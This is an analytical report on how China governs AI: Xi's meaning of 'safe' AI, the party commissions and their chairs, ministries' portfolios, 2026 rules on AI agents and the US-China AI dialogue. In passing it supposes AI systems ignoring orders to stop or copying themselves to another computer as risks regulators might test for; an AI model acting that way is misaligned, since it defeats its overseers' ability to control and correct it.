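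The case for reading "safe" as political control rests mostly on what regulators already do. Wagner and Zhou wrote in 2025 that existing rules focused mainly on political content, privacy and bias. A ministry told to make AI "safe" might simply enforce those rules more strictly, for example by checking more carefully how chatbots answer questions about the party's history.

The case that Xi means catastrophic risk has become stronger since then. In the January text he listed loss of control separately from ethical failures and misuse of data, so he probably didn't mean offensive content. In July he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. An inherent risk would come from the model itself, such as an AI agent that ignores an order to stop, and a secondary risk from its wider effects, such as mass unemployment. The standards committee warned in 2024 about AI competing with humans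 for control, so at least some Chinese officials were thinking about extreme outcomes well before Xi used the phrase.

Arcesati thinks Xi may be more worried that AI will behave unpredictably, but she is not sure that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about systems whose goals differ from those of their makers. She points to an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the Shanghai speech, which seemed to favour a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power as machines do more of their thinking. A society could lose that kind of control even if every AI system followed its instructions.

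Lu thinks the tone changed because Chinese models approached the frontier, which made it harder for their makers and regulators to treat dangerous capabilities as a distant problem. She also thinks China wants foreign governments to see it as a responsible leader, and leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. A diplomatic motive would explain the Shanghai speech quite well but the January speech poorly, because Xi gave that one to the Politburo in private.

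Xi probably means both. Nothing he has said suggests that he wants looser political control of AI, and by 2026 he was also referring to systems that humans might fail to control. How seriously he takes that danger is unknown, since he has not publicly described a case in which he would accept slower progress to avoid it.

Xi's vague language leaves regulators to decide much of what it means in practice. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and public AI services, can quote his call for controllable AI when it orders a company to change a chatbot's political answers. A technical agency can quote the same words to justify testing whether a model will copy itself to another computer.

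## The central commissions and who chairs them

When two agencies draw different orders from the same speech, a central commission usually settles the matter. Six of these party bodies deal with AI as part of a wider field, and no commission is known to deal with AI alone. As far as the public record shows, Xi chairs four of the six, Cai Qi chairs the one for the internet, and Ding Xuexiang chairs the one for science and technology.

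### How a commission gets things done

A ministry has a budget, full-time staff and legal powers, so it can publish binding rules and pay out grants. A central commission is more like a recurring meeting. Its members are mostly ministers and party leaders with other full-time jobs, and it depends on an office to prepare its meetings and follow up on its decisions. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the commissions have no legal means of enforcing their decisions and no outside oversight. Ministries still obey them, because the ministers often sit on the commission and its chair outranks them.

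Suppose the NDRC wants new AI data centres in the west, where electricity is cheap, and the industry ministry wants them near factories in the east. The two have the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. A commission can choose one plan and give each ministry its share of the work.

A proposal usually starts in a ministry or in the commission's office, which drafts a text and collects comments. The members approve the draft or send it back. If the question is important enough, the commission passes its decision up to the Standing Committee. The office then tells the ministries what to do, and they publish the resulting rules, usually in their own names.

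Outsiders can rarely follow a decision through all these steps, but they can partly trace one about science funding. In *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Goodrich (2024) pieced together how the commission works from scattered official notices. When the Ministry of Finance published rules on central government money for local science, it disclosed that the commission had reviewed and approved them. Ministries also report to the commission's office on their science projects twice a year.

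For AI, only the last part of the route is public. The State Council published the AI Plus plan in August 2025. In January 2026, eight departments, including the industry ministry, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that aimed to secure the supply of key AI technologies by 2027, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). In CSET's translation, the manufacturing plan's opening lines list carrying out the State Council's plan as one of its purposes. There is no public information on whether a party commission discussed AI Plus before the State Council published it.

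The CAC can skip some of these steps because it is both the cyberspace commission's office and a government regulator that can write rules and punish companies. If the commission decides that chatbots need stricter checks, its own office can draft and enforce the rule. Asia Society calls the CAC unusually prominent for a commission's office and says it usually leads the response to new online technologies such as chatbots and deepfakes.

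### The six commissions

The party doesn't publish a current list of chairs, so the table gives the date of the latest good evidence for each one.

| Commission | Chair | Evidence from | Office | Known act on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace affairs | Cai Qi | July 2025 | The CAC | Issued a national digital plan in 2021 that covered AI; its office leads on chatbot rules |
| National security | Xi Jinping | May 2023 | Its own party office | Called in May 2023 for better security governance of AI |
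| Deepening reform | Xi Jinping | July 2025 | Its own party office | Approved guidelines in March 2019 on combining AI with the wider economy |
| Finance and economy | Xi Jinping | July 2025 | Its own party office | Told officials in May 2023 to seize the wave of new technologies, including AI |
| Military-civil fusion | Xi Jinping | July 2024 | An office under the executive vice premier | None known |
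| Science and technology | Ding Xuexiang | January 2026 | The Ministry of Science and Technology | None known |

The finance and economy commission is easy to confuse with Li Qiang's newer Central Finance Commission, which supervises banks and markets. Xi's chairmanship of the finance and economy commission is well documented. For example, study materials from Sichuan Agricultural University list his remarks from its sixth meeting, which he presided over in July 2025.

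The evidence for Cai is less direct. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cited three unnamed officials who said that Xi had appointed him to the cyberspace commission. *Analysis of Cai Qi’s Taking Over* (Tzou 2024) noted that, by the newspaper's account, Cai already led the commission in the first half of 2023. The commission, which sits above China's main chatbot regulator, therefore seems to have had a new leader for most of a year before the public learned of it. Another unannounced change could have happened since, especially in the national security and military-civil fusion commissions, where the evidence is oldest.

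The commissions' known acts on AI are limited, and two of them are single sentences in summaries of meetings about other things. The clearest case of a commission approving a policy specifically about AI is the 2019 guidelines, which came from the reform commission, chaired by Xi. Asia Society calls it arguably the country's most influential policymaking body, because Xi uses it more than any other to change the economic system. It has also dealt with research evaluation, key technologies and the commercial use of research, so Xi can take up science policy there without chairing the science commission.

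### Why there may be no commission for AI

In July 2025 Jamestown reproduced a list of ten central bodies from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and none of them was for AI. The list is unofficial and leaves out the national security and military-civil fusion commissions, so it is only weak evidence that no central AI commission exists.

A better reason to doubt that a secret AI commission exists is that such bodies are hard to hide. The science commission has published almost nothing about itself, but ministries and city governments have mentioned it repeatedly because they need to show whose approval they have. They would probably also mention an AI commission that gave orders to ministries. The closest known body is an office that the science ministry and 14 other agencies set up in 2017 to carry out that year's AI plan, and it ranks far below a party commission. Computer chips,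 by contrast, have had their own State Council leading group, under a vice premier, since 2014.

No single commission is in charge of AI, so which one handles a question depends on how officials describe it. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If officials worry about what the public might do with it, the question belongs to the cyberspace commission. If they fear an attack on the power grid, the national security commission has a claim, and if they want state laboratories to use the model, so does the science commission. Neither Cai nor Ding can overrule the other, so a serious disagreement between their commissions would have to go to the Standing Committee or to Xi.

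This arrangement gives Xi more influence over AI than a single commission under someone else would. It also makes mistakes more likely, because each body can assume that another is handling a problem.

### The 2023 reorganisation

The Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC) was created as part of a wide reorganisation of party and state that the Central Committee approved in early 2023. Xiao Jie, the State Council's secretary-general, explained the reasons to the legislature on 7 March, saying that China faced international competition in technology and "external containment and suppression", and had to direct its scientists better to master key technologies. He asked the legislature to approve only the changes to the State Council. The CSTC is a party body, so the party could create it without the legislature's vote.

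CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) translates the relevant part of the plan. The CSTC studies major strategies and policies, decides on national research tasks and projects, and arranges the national laboratories. It also coordinates civilian and military science. It replaced four separate leading groups:

- one for building national laboratories
- one for science and technology in general
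- one for reforming the research system
- one for the medium- and long-term science plan

Premier Li Keqiang had led the general group since 2018. Abolishing these groups moved the top level of science policy from the government to the party, and Asia Society judged that the State Council's role had weakened significantly.

The party gave the new Central Finance Commission its own office but handed the CSTC's office work to the Ministry of Science and Technology. According to the University of Marburg's *The Technocracy* (2025), the entire ministry now serves as the CSTC's executive office. The ministry gave up managing individual research projects, and other ministries took over its work on farming, high-tech industry and foreign experts.

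It is debatable whether the ministry gained or lost. Trivium China's *Hush, hush, hurry hurry sci-tech come to Xi* (2023) argued that closer ties to the party gave it more authority over other agencies. But Trivium also thought that party leaders distrusted the ministry's staff, and Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023) describes the ministry as under the commission's jurisdiction. The ministry probably now has less independence and more influence. Another ministry can easily ignore a letter from the science ministry about laboratory spending, but ignoring it is much harder if the letter passes on a decision by a member of the Standing Committee.

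The reorganisation also moved some of the CAC's work to a new National Data Administration. Under the full Chinese text of the plan, the new agency took over the CAC's duties on smart cities, digital public services and data sharing between departments. The NDRC, which manages the agency, also transferred some of its own data duties to it. The CAC kept its powers over online content and security. As a result, the officials who promote the economic use of data now work mostly apart from those who police the internet.

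### What is known about the CSTC

The party published no summary of the CSTC's first meeting, and the date is uncertain. Trivium learned that it had happened from an unrelated notice of 15 August 2023. Trivium guessed the first week of June, because the science ministry's reports on its own meetings changed in tone around then. The tone could have changed for other reasons, so a July meeting is quite possible. The Beijing city government later disclosed that the commission had met at least three times by January 2024, and Goodrich infers from this that it meets roughly every quarter.

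Ding is the only member whose identity is well established. The Ministry of Natural Resources has said it has a seat, and Goodrich thinks it very likely that ministers from the other main science-related ministries do too. The science minister probably runs the office. The commission seems to have both full members and standing members, so a smaller group could handle some business between full meetings. Two expert committees report to the commission.

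More is known about what the CSTC approves. In November 2023 it issued a plan that made Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong bay area international innovation centres, with a second tier of regional centres in Chengdu-Chongqing, Wuhan and Xi'an. The commission also approved a national project on exploring and mining deep underground, and its office approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting very deep oil.

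In September 2024 Goodrich found almost no public reference to the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors, though he was almost certain that it worked on both in secret. That is plausible, because the commission chooses national research projects and China's leaders mention these two technologies more than any others. But the public record doesn't show what any such work involves. It could be anything from funding university research to deciding which laboratories get scarce chips. The secrecy may mean that the work is sensitive, since officials were willing to publicise oil drilling.

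### Why Ding and not Xi

Ding Xuexiang, not Xi, directs the CSTC. This became public 15 months after the party announced the commission, when Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024), a report on a speech to scientists, identified Ding as its director. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) used the title again in January 2026.

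Later reports leave out Ding's commission post. When he told an assembly of leading scientists in July 2026 to use AI to speed up discovery, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) called him only vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee. He still held both positions when he met foreign scientists on 21 October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026). Xinhua probably chose the title to suit the occasion, and there is no public sign of a successor at the commission.

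One explanation for Ding's appointment is that Xi has delegated real authority over science policy. The CSTC approves spending rules, laboratories and regional plans, which goes well beyond advising, and nothing public suggests that Xi checks each decision. Ding also spent nearly two decades in materials research and science administration, and Goodrich notes that he is the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. Goodrich infers that Xi wanted someone who knew the field.

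The other explanation is that the CSTC matters less than the bodies Xi chairs himself, but the formal evidence for this is weak. The reform plan gives the CSTC the same type of status as other central commissions, and the University of Marburg places it at the level of the Standing Committee. Science policy did move to a more junior leader, since Ding ranks sixth in the party and the premier, who led the previous leading group for science, ranks second. But a commission is a more powerful kind of body than a leading group.

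In practice, though, the chair makes a big difference. A minister who loses an argument when Xi presides has nobody left to appeal to, but one overruled by Ding could try to reach Xi or get the subject onto the agenda of Xi's reform commission. That commission also had the job of coordinating the reorganisation that created the CSTC.

Military technology illustrates the difference. Ding's commission is meant to coordinate civilian and military science, but Xi chairs the separate commission for military-civil fusion. Asia Society lists the executive vice premier, a post Ding holds, as head of that commission's office. If the army wanted first use of a civilian laboratory's computers, the request could come before both commissions, and Ding would chair the first and run the office of the second under Xi.

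Both explanations are probably partly right. Ding seems to hold delegated authority over a large amount of civilian science, but to have much less freedom on questions that Xi follows personally. Judging by Xi's speeches, AI is now one of those questions. Ding may well prepare decisions on it, but he probably couldn't make a major one against Xi's wishes.

### The 2025 regulations

The party calls these commissions its "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions". It has never published an official list of them, and it did not publicly mention a rulebook for them as a group until 2025. The Politburo reviewed such a rulebook on 30 June 2025. Jamestown noted that "review" could mean that the rules were still in draft or that the party was amending rules it already used internally.

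According to the official summary in Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), the meeting described the commissions as a way to strengthen the party centre's leadership over major initiatives. It also warned them against taking over other bodies' functions or "overstepping boundaries". The CSTC, for instance, might decide that China needs a new type of AI chip, but it should leave the ministries to select and pay the research teams.

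Xi has driven much of his agenda through these commissions, so rules about their procedures could be a way to restrain him. The summary also did not mention Xi's status as the party's "core" or his official doctrine. Jamestown counted only two earlier omissions of this kind among 28 summaries from the same Politburo, and said the warning about overstepping could be a criticism of Xi himself.

Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, doubted that anyone was checking Xi's power and thought the regulations were more likely a way for him to ensure officials fully implemented his decisions. The summary also contained phrases closely associated with his rule, such as "centralized and unified leadership".

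Bishop's interpretation is stronger. The warning about overstepping makes most sense as an instruction to the commissions, whose offices can easily start doing the ministries' work. The two earlier omissions of Xi's "core" title followed meetings on fairly routine subjects, and rules of procedure are routine too. Xi also chaired the finance and economy commission the next day, which would be odd if his colleagues had just begun to take the commissions away from him.

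Jamestown wrote that the Central Committee's next plenum would give the clearest signal of whether Xi was in control. That plenum met in October 2025, and its communiqué again called on the party to unite around Xi as its core. He kept all his main posts. This doesn't rule out a private compromise, but it leaves little support for the idea that he was losing power.

However, several commissions have met less regularly in Xi's third term, which Jamestown said could reflect growing limits on their power. It could also mean that their offices now settle more business in writing. If so, the people who run those offices matter more to AI policy than they appear to from the public membership lists.

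Cai Qi would gain from such a change whichever reading is right. He heads the party's General Office, which handles the leadership's paperwork, and is the first person since the Mao era to do so while sitting on the Standing Committee. In April 2025 he hosted a national meeting of the officials who run party offices. The meeting called on them to improve how policy is carried out and to act as "political gatekeepers". If the new regulations send more of the commissions' work through such offices, Cai may be able to speed up or slow down proposals from commissions he doesn't chair, including Ding's.

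## Which leaders and ministries hold the technology portfolios

Below Xi, Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang, Zhang Guoqing, He Lifeng and Cai Qi together supervise most technology work. Each has a portfolio of ministries and subjects that he oversees. The State Council doesn't publish a full list of its leaders' portfolios, so outsiders work out part of the division from job titles and who attends which meetings.

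The five mostly steer and approve policy, while agencies below them write the detailed rules. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to China's AI bureaucracy, notes that almost all of the country's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC. The State Council issued the two big development plans, in 2017 and 2025. Sheehan has studied Chinese AI policy for years but warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, because turf wars in Beijing are very hard to follow from outside.

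### The five leaders

Li Qiang, as premier, has the widest portfolio. He launched the AI Plus programme and, in January 2025, invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the government's annual report. That July, at the Shanghai AI conference, he proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li often presents the government's AI policy, but he is not known to have settled a dispute over AI between two agencies.

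Ding Xuexiang's portfolio as executive vice premier includes the NDRC and the finance ministry, according to Sheehan, and he also directs the CSTC, so he supervises both economic planning and science policy. In May 2026 state television showed him touring laboratories, companies and universities, including Huawei's chip research lab, which Trivium China called secretive. Like Xi's own visits, the tour is not evidence of a decision.

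Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In AI, he is best known for representing China at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. China had sent only a vice minister of science, the former AI researcher Wu Zhaohui, to the first such summit, held in Britain in 2023. The higher rank may reflect the invitations more than Zhang's importance. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at leader level.

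He Lifeng is the vice premier for the economy and for trade talks with the United States, and he runs the office of Xi's finance and economy commission. He joined the NDRC in 2014 and later led it, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie headed it in 2026. He Lifeng's main documented work on AI is the dialogue with Washington.

Cai Qi runs no government ministry but supervises the CAC through the cyberspace commission. His name does not appear on any published AI decision, but the party rarely reports what the commission does, so the absence of his name is weak evidence that he stays out of AI policy.

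Several of these portfolios overlap at the NDRC. If it wanted to subsidise computing power for start-ups, Ding would be its formal supervisor, He Lifeng could raise the idea in Xi's commission, and Li could put it before the State Council. Sheehan admits that he doesn't know the combined effect of these connections. They could give the NDRC three sponsors or three people who can delay its plans.

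### Leaders from laboratories and arms companies

The 2022 party congress promoted an unusual number of people who had worked in science or the defence industry. Going by their official biographies, at least six of the 24 Politburo members chosen that year had substantial careers of this kind:

- Ding Xuexiang worked at a materials research institute in Shanghai.
- Zhang Guoqing ran Norinco, a large state arms manufacturer.
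- Ma Xingrui ran a state company that builds rockets and satellites.
- Yuan Jiajun led the project that built the Shenzhou crewed spacecraft.
- Chen Jining is an environmental scientist and a former president of Tsinghua University.
- Li Ganjie is a nuclear engineer who headed the nuclear safety agency.

Only Ding had been on the previous Politburo. The total depends on what counts as science, and including medicine would add Yin Li, a public health specialist.

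The promotions suggest that Xi values people who have managed large technical projects, but they are much weaker evidence of who decides on AI. None of the six made his career in computing, and only Ding and Zhang received national technology portfolios. Ma, Yuan and Chen went to run Xinjiang, Chongqing and Shanghai respectively. Cai Qi, who supervises the main AI regulator, and He Lifeng, who leads the talks with Washington, both rose through party and economic posts.

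### What each ministry controls

Seven bodies do most of the government's work on AI. The table draws mainly on Sheehan's account.

| Body | Main work on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and labels; registration and testing of public services | Most of its experience is in policing online content |
| NDRC | AI Plus, the national computing network, and data policy through the National Data Administration | No published mandate to coordinate AI policy |
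| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advice on long-term research, money for major projects, and the CSTC's office work | Little direct part in AI regulation since 2023 |
| MIIT | AI in industry, technical standards, testing and certification | Usually co-signs the CAC's rules and does not lead on them |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police enforcement | Does not lead on the main AI rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Tests related to cyber vulnerabilities | Publishes very little about this work |
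| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks on AI | No known power over Chinese companies or models |

The CAC has the most direct contact with AI companies. In a 2025 paper on the history of China's AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment counted 238 generative AI services that filed with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. For years the CAC tested mostly for politically sensitive answers. Since about 2024 the CAC and the bodies under it have also worked on psychological harm, AI-assisted hacking and the risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Two of those bodies, a standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre, published a second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2025. The new version covers extreme risks such as loss of human control at length, and a working group of the standards committee is now turning its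 list of risks into technical standards.

MIIT's influence is less visible. Its research academy, CAICT, and the industry standards bodies do much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. For example, if the CAC requires chatbots to resist attempts to trick them, an engineer still has to define what counts as a trick and how many failures are acceptable, and those choices could affect a company more than the rule itself.

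The two security ministries are the hardest to assess. If criminals used a chatbot to defraud pensioners, the police under the Ministry of Public Security would investigate. If a new model could find unknown flaws in banking software, the Ministry of State Security, which also gathers foreign intelligence, would have reasons both to get the flaws fixed and to keep them for its own use, and it is not known how the ministry weighs these.

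Responsibility for AI also moves between agencies. The science ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of AI research, but MIIT took the lead on the final rules in 2025. Carnegie describes the science ministry as the main AI agency from 2017 to early 2020, when the priority was growth. The CAC took over during the crackdown on technology companies that followed, and the NDRC gained influence alongside it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Carnegie argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind, which fits these three periods well. For the period after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when the technology looked strong and the economy weak, Carnegie listed the key agency as "TBD".

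### The NDRC's unannounced role

According to Sheehan, the NDRC has coordinated AI policy across the government since some time after ChatGPT's release. China's leaders were alarmed at how far their companies had fallen behind, and they apparently wanted an agency focused on growth to balance the CAC. They never announced the NDRC's role. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads an interagency working group, but he could not confirm it, and he doesn't know how well the coordination works.

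The public evidence for this role is indirect. The NDRC was the second of seven agencies to sign the July 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. Carnegie treats this as a sign of influence, because signature order affects budgets and careers in the Chinese system. But the NDRC's place could be a matter of protocol, since the signatures after the CAC's follow the State Council's standard order of ministries, in which the NDRC always comes near the top.

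The fact that the NDRC signed at all is more significant. It had not signed the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so someone had decided by mid-2023 that the economic planners should have a say. The final rules were also milder than the CAC's April 2023 draft, which would have held developers to a practically impossible standard of truth and accuracy in their training data. The NDRC may have helped to soften them, but academics and companies were also lobbying for changes, and no public document separates their influence from the NDRC's.

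Carnegie also describes an attempt to have officials check new regulations for their effect on the economy and business confidence. These checks would give the NDRC a regular reason to comment on other agencies' drafts. Chinese agencies competed in 2024 to own the AI Safety and Development Association, and Sheehan was told that it ended up under the NDRC, which is another clue to the commission's role.

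However, the NDRC did not sign the March 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content. A coordinator doesn't need to sign everything, and labelling is close to the CAC's traditional work, but the omission suggests that not every AI rule has to go through the NDRC. Sheehan also co-wrote the Carnegie paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

The NDRC probably coordinates AI policy in some form, since the State Council publicly gave it that job for AI Plus in 2025. Whether the NDRC can make the CAC change a rule is much less certain. A coordinator without a published mandate depends on other agencies believing that the top leaders support it, even when those agencies disagree with it.

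### Who could block the 2026 opinions on AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued "opinions" on AI agents. Opinions are policy guidance that Chinese officials are expected to follow, but they usually contain no penalties for companies. Trivium China described these as the groundwork for the country's first policy framework specifically for agents, with the familiar aim of speeding up development while strengthening security.

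The CAC probably led the drafting, because the lead agency normally comes first on a joint document and Trivium lists the CAC first. But MIIT's engineers may well have supplied the technical parts, and the NDRC the parts about economic uses.

All three had to agree to the final text. Under 2012 rules on official documents, the heads of all the issuing bodies must sign a joint document, and the drafters must consult any other department whose work it affects. Suppose the CAC wanted every agent to ask its user before spending money, and MIIT objected that this would make a factory's purchasing agent useless. MIIT's minister could refuse to sign until the CAC agreed to, say, an exemption for businesses.

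This veto is limited, because the CAC could drop the disputed passage, issue a narrower document on its own, or appeal to more senior leaders. In an appeal, Cai would speak for the CAC, Ding for the NDRC and Zhang for MIIT. Zhang is the most junior because he is not on the Standing Committee, so MIIT would probably lose if Cai and Ding both opposed it. If Cai and Ding disagreed, the Standing Committee or Xi would decide.

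The opinions did not need signatures from the Ministry of Public Security or the science ministry, and neither signed. Both could still have objected during consultation. They may get another chance to influence policy on agents, because binding rules would need a new document and perhaps more signatories.

The joint signatures show only that all three agencies accepted the opinions. It is not known whether any of them threatened to block the text. The NDRC and the CAC could each sign without giving up much because the text promises both faster development and stronger security. The harder choices between those two aims probably remain for later rules.

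### Whom Beijing sends to talk to Washington

The AI dialogue with the United States is a rare public test of who holds these portfolios, because China has to choose who represents it. Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, as a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In September the two sides agreed on its form. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced regular exchanges on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

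Beijing sent He Lifeng to its AI dialogue with the United States. According to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, he and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set up the dialogue within the existing trade talks and held a first session during the round of 20 to 23 September.

This was a change from earlier talks, because he is a Politburo member and far senior to the foreign ministry departments that had led the Chinese side. The department for North America led it at a meeting with US officials in Geneva in 2024, which officials from the CAC, the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the party's foreign affairs commission also attended. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the head of the arms control department, which coordinates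 the ministry's work on AI, co-chaired a similar meeting with Britain a year later.

The foreign ministry still speaks about the new dialogue but does not seem to run it. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the next session would be and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask "the competent department", according to a Beijing Daily report carried by Wallstreetcn.

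Beijing probably chose He Lifeng for the talks because Bessent leads for the United States and He was already Bessent's counterpart on trade. Sheehan named him as the logical choice for that reason before the September talks. If Washington had chosen its science adviser, Beijing might have sent Ding or the science minister, so the choice doesn't necessarily mean that He is now in charge of AI. Sending He also suggests that Beijing is content to discuss AI alongside tariffs and chips, and it may hope to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

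The other Chinese participants would reveal more. UDN reported in November that the next session would be on the 27th and that the two teams had been discussing who should attend. If He's deputy were an NDRC vice-chair, that would strengthen the case that the NDRC coordinates AI policy. A large group from the CAC would suggest that the two sides planned to discuss model testing. Bessent has said that future sessions could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trade negotiators would struggle to handle those subjects without help from the technical and security agencies.

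Some questions, such as the military use of AI, are outside He's portfolio. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, and doesn't mention the armed forces. Whatever Xi promised about military AI, a vice premier for the economy could not have promised it for him, because the army doesn't answer to the State Council.

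He would face a similar problem with civilian AI. If he and Bessent agreed to exchange safety test results on new models, the CAC would probably have to collect the results from Chinese companies. The CAC answers to Cai, who outranks He, so He would need Cai's cooperation or an instruction from Xi.

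## How expert advice reaches the top leaders

The leaders who supervise AI did not train as computer scientists, so they rely on others to tell them what the technology can do. These advisers have no vote, but they can change what a leader believes or which options he considers. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether advice changed a decision on AI policy in China, because they would need to know what the leader would have decided without it.

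Experts have at least six ways to reach the top leaders. The last column of the table is mostly judgement, because there is usually no evidence of warnings that never reached them.

| Channel | Who picks the adviser | Who can soften or stop the message | Can bad news pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo lectures | The party's policy research office, probably with Xi's approval | The same office, during months of preparation | Yes about technology, hardly ever about Xi's own policies |
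| National academies | Existing members elect new ones | The academy's leaders, whom the party appoints | Yes, especially if it supports a request for funding |
| Committees attached to the CSTC | Not public | Probably the science ministry and the CSTC | Unknown |
| Internal reports | Party schools, academies and other institutions | Each editor and office on the way up | Probably the best chance, because the public never reads them |
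| Ministry think tanks | The ministry | The ministry | Yes, unless the ministry is to blame |
| Meetings with founders | Presumably the leaders' staff | Almost nobody once the founder is speaking | Possible, but risky for the founder |

### Lecturers at study sessions

Two scientists have lectured the Politburo at sessions on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University, who spoke in 2018, works on video compression and computer vision. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who spoke in 2025, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and more recently on robotics. Both also made suggestions, according to the official summaries translated by DigiChina and CSET (2025), but the party published neither the lectures nor the suggestions.

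Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, pieced together how the party prepares these lectures. Politburo members and central bodies propose topics, and the general secretary presumably makes the final choice. The Central Policy Research Office, the party's in-house think tank, then works with ministries and universities to find a lecturer, and presumably vets the text. Qin Yaqing, a foreign policy scholar who lectured in 2004, recalled preparing his 45-minute talk over four months and several mock seminars. ChinaTalk reports that a lecture can go through three dress rehearsals. Any point that Xi might not welcome would therefore have to get through months of review by people whose job is to satisfy him.

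Gore thinks the sessions have become less useful for learning. Scholars gave all 88 lectures during Hu Jintao's first term, whereas Xi invited 35 officials, executives and other non-scholars during his first term. Hu's format allotted 80 minutes to the lecturer, 30 to discussion and 10 to the chairman. Gore estimates that Xi would have needed 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud the published text of his first speech. He concludes that the sessions are turning into policy signalling or "political charade". The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), however, describes them as a way to get advice and refine the leaders' thinking, as well as to align the party behind a position.

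Gore's argument is more convincing for ideology than for AI. His best example is a session on Marxist economics, a subject on which Xi evidently felt more qualified than the lecturer. For sessions on AI, quantum technology and blockchain, the party invited working scientists who were all members of a national academy. The advice may also have its effect before the session, because the staff who spend months checking the lecture are the kind of people who draft party documents.

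Zhang Li, an education ministry researcher, claimed that his 2006 lecture had changed policy. He said it set off a heated discussion of rural schools, and the government later raised subsidies for poor rural pupils. But he was judging his own influence, and the ministry may have planned the subsidies already.

The national legislature also holds lectures and is more open about them. The full text of a 2018 talk on AI by Tan Tieniu, another computer vision specialist, is public, and DigiChina published it in English (Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). This text is the closest available guide to what a lecture for senior officials contains, although the legislature's standing committee has much less power than the Politburo.

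### The academies and the CSTC's committees

China has two national academies in science and technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs a large network of research institutes, while the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to which Gao and Zheng belong, mainly honours and consults engineers. Members elect new members, so a scientist needs his peers' respect to join, but the party chooses the academies' presidents.

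The academies sometimes sign official rules as well as giving advice. In September 2023 both joined the Ministry of Science and Technology and seven other bodies in signing rules on the ethical review of research. According to the notice, the CSTC had approved the rules. The rules apply to science in general, but they require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up ethics committees, so they are the closest known thing to a CSTC decision on AI.

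Scientists can be quite frank about China's technical weaknesses. In 2018 the science ministry's own newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies, including chip-making machines, for which China depended on foreigners. This kind of bad news is easier to deliver than a warning that a favourite project should stop, because the obvious remedy for a technical weakness is more money for science.

The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, one of the CSTC's two expert committees, worked for more than two years before officials acknowledged it, according to Feng's *China's top science and technology advisory commission emerges from the dark*. The acknowledgement came when a meeting chaired by Xi discussed one of the commission's reports. Xinhua credited it with advice on science planning, the pandemic and carbon emissions, but its membership remained secret. It has reported to the CSTC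 since the 2023 reorganisation, according to the plan translated by CSET. The CSTC, under Ding, may now filter advice that once went to Xi more directly, though Xi could still ask for the reports himself.

The other body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, lost rank in the same reorganisation. A draft of the government's ethics guidelines, also translated by CSET, had called it the highest body for advice, review and regulation in its field. It is now an expert committee under the CSTC and no longer a decision-making body of the State Council. It could warn the CSTC that an AI experiment was too dangerous, but there is no public sign that it could stop the experiment on its own authority.

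Goodrich found that the CSTC's office also circulates reports on scientific developments in China and abroad to the commission's members and to ministries. Its staff can therefore decide whether a minister reads about a new AI safety result or a new chip, even if they don't recommend anything.

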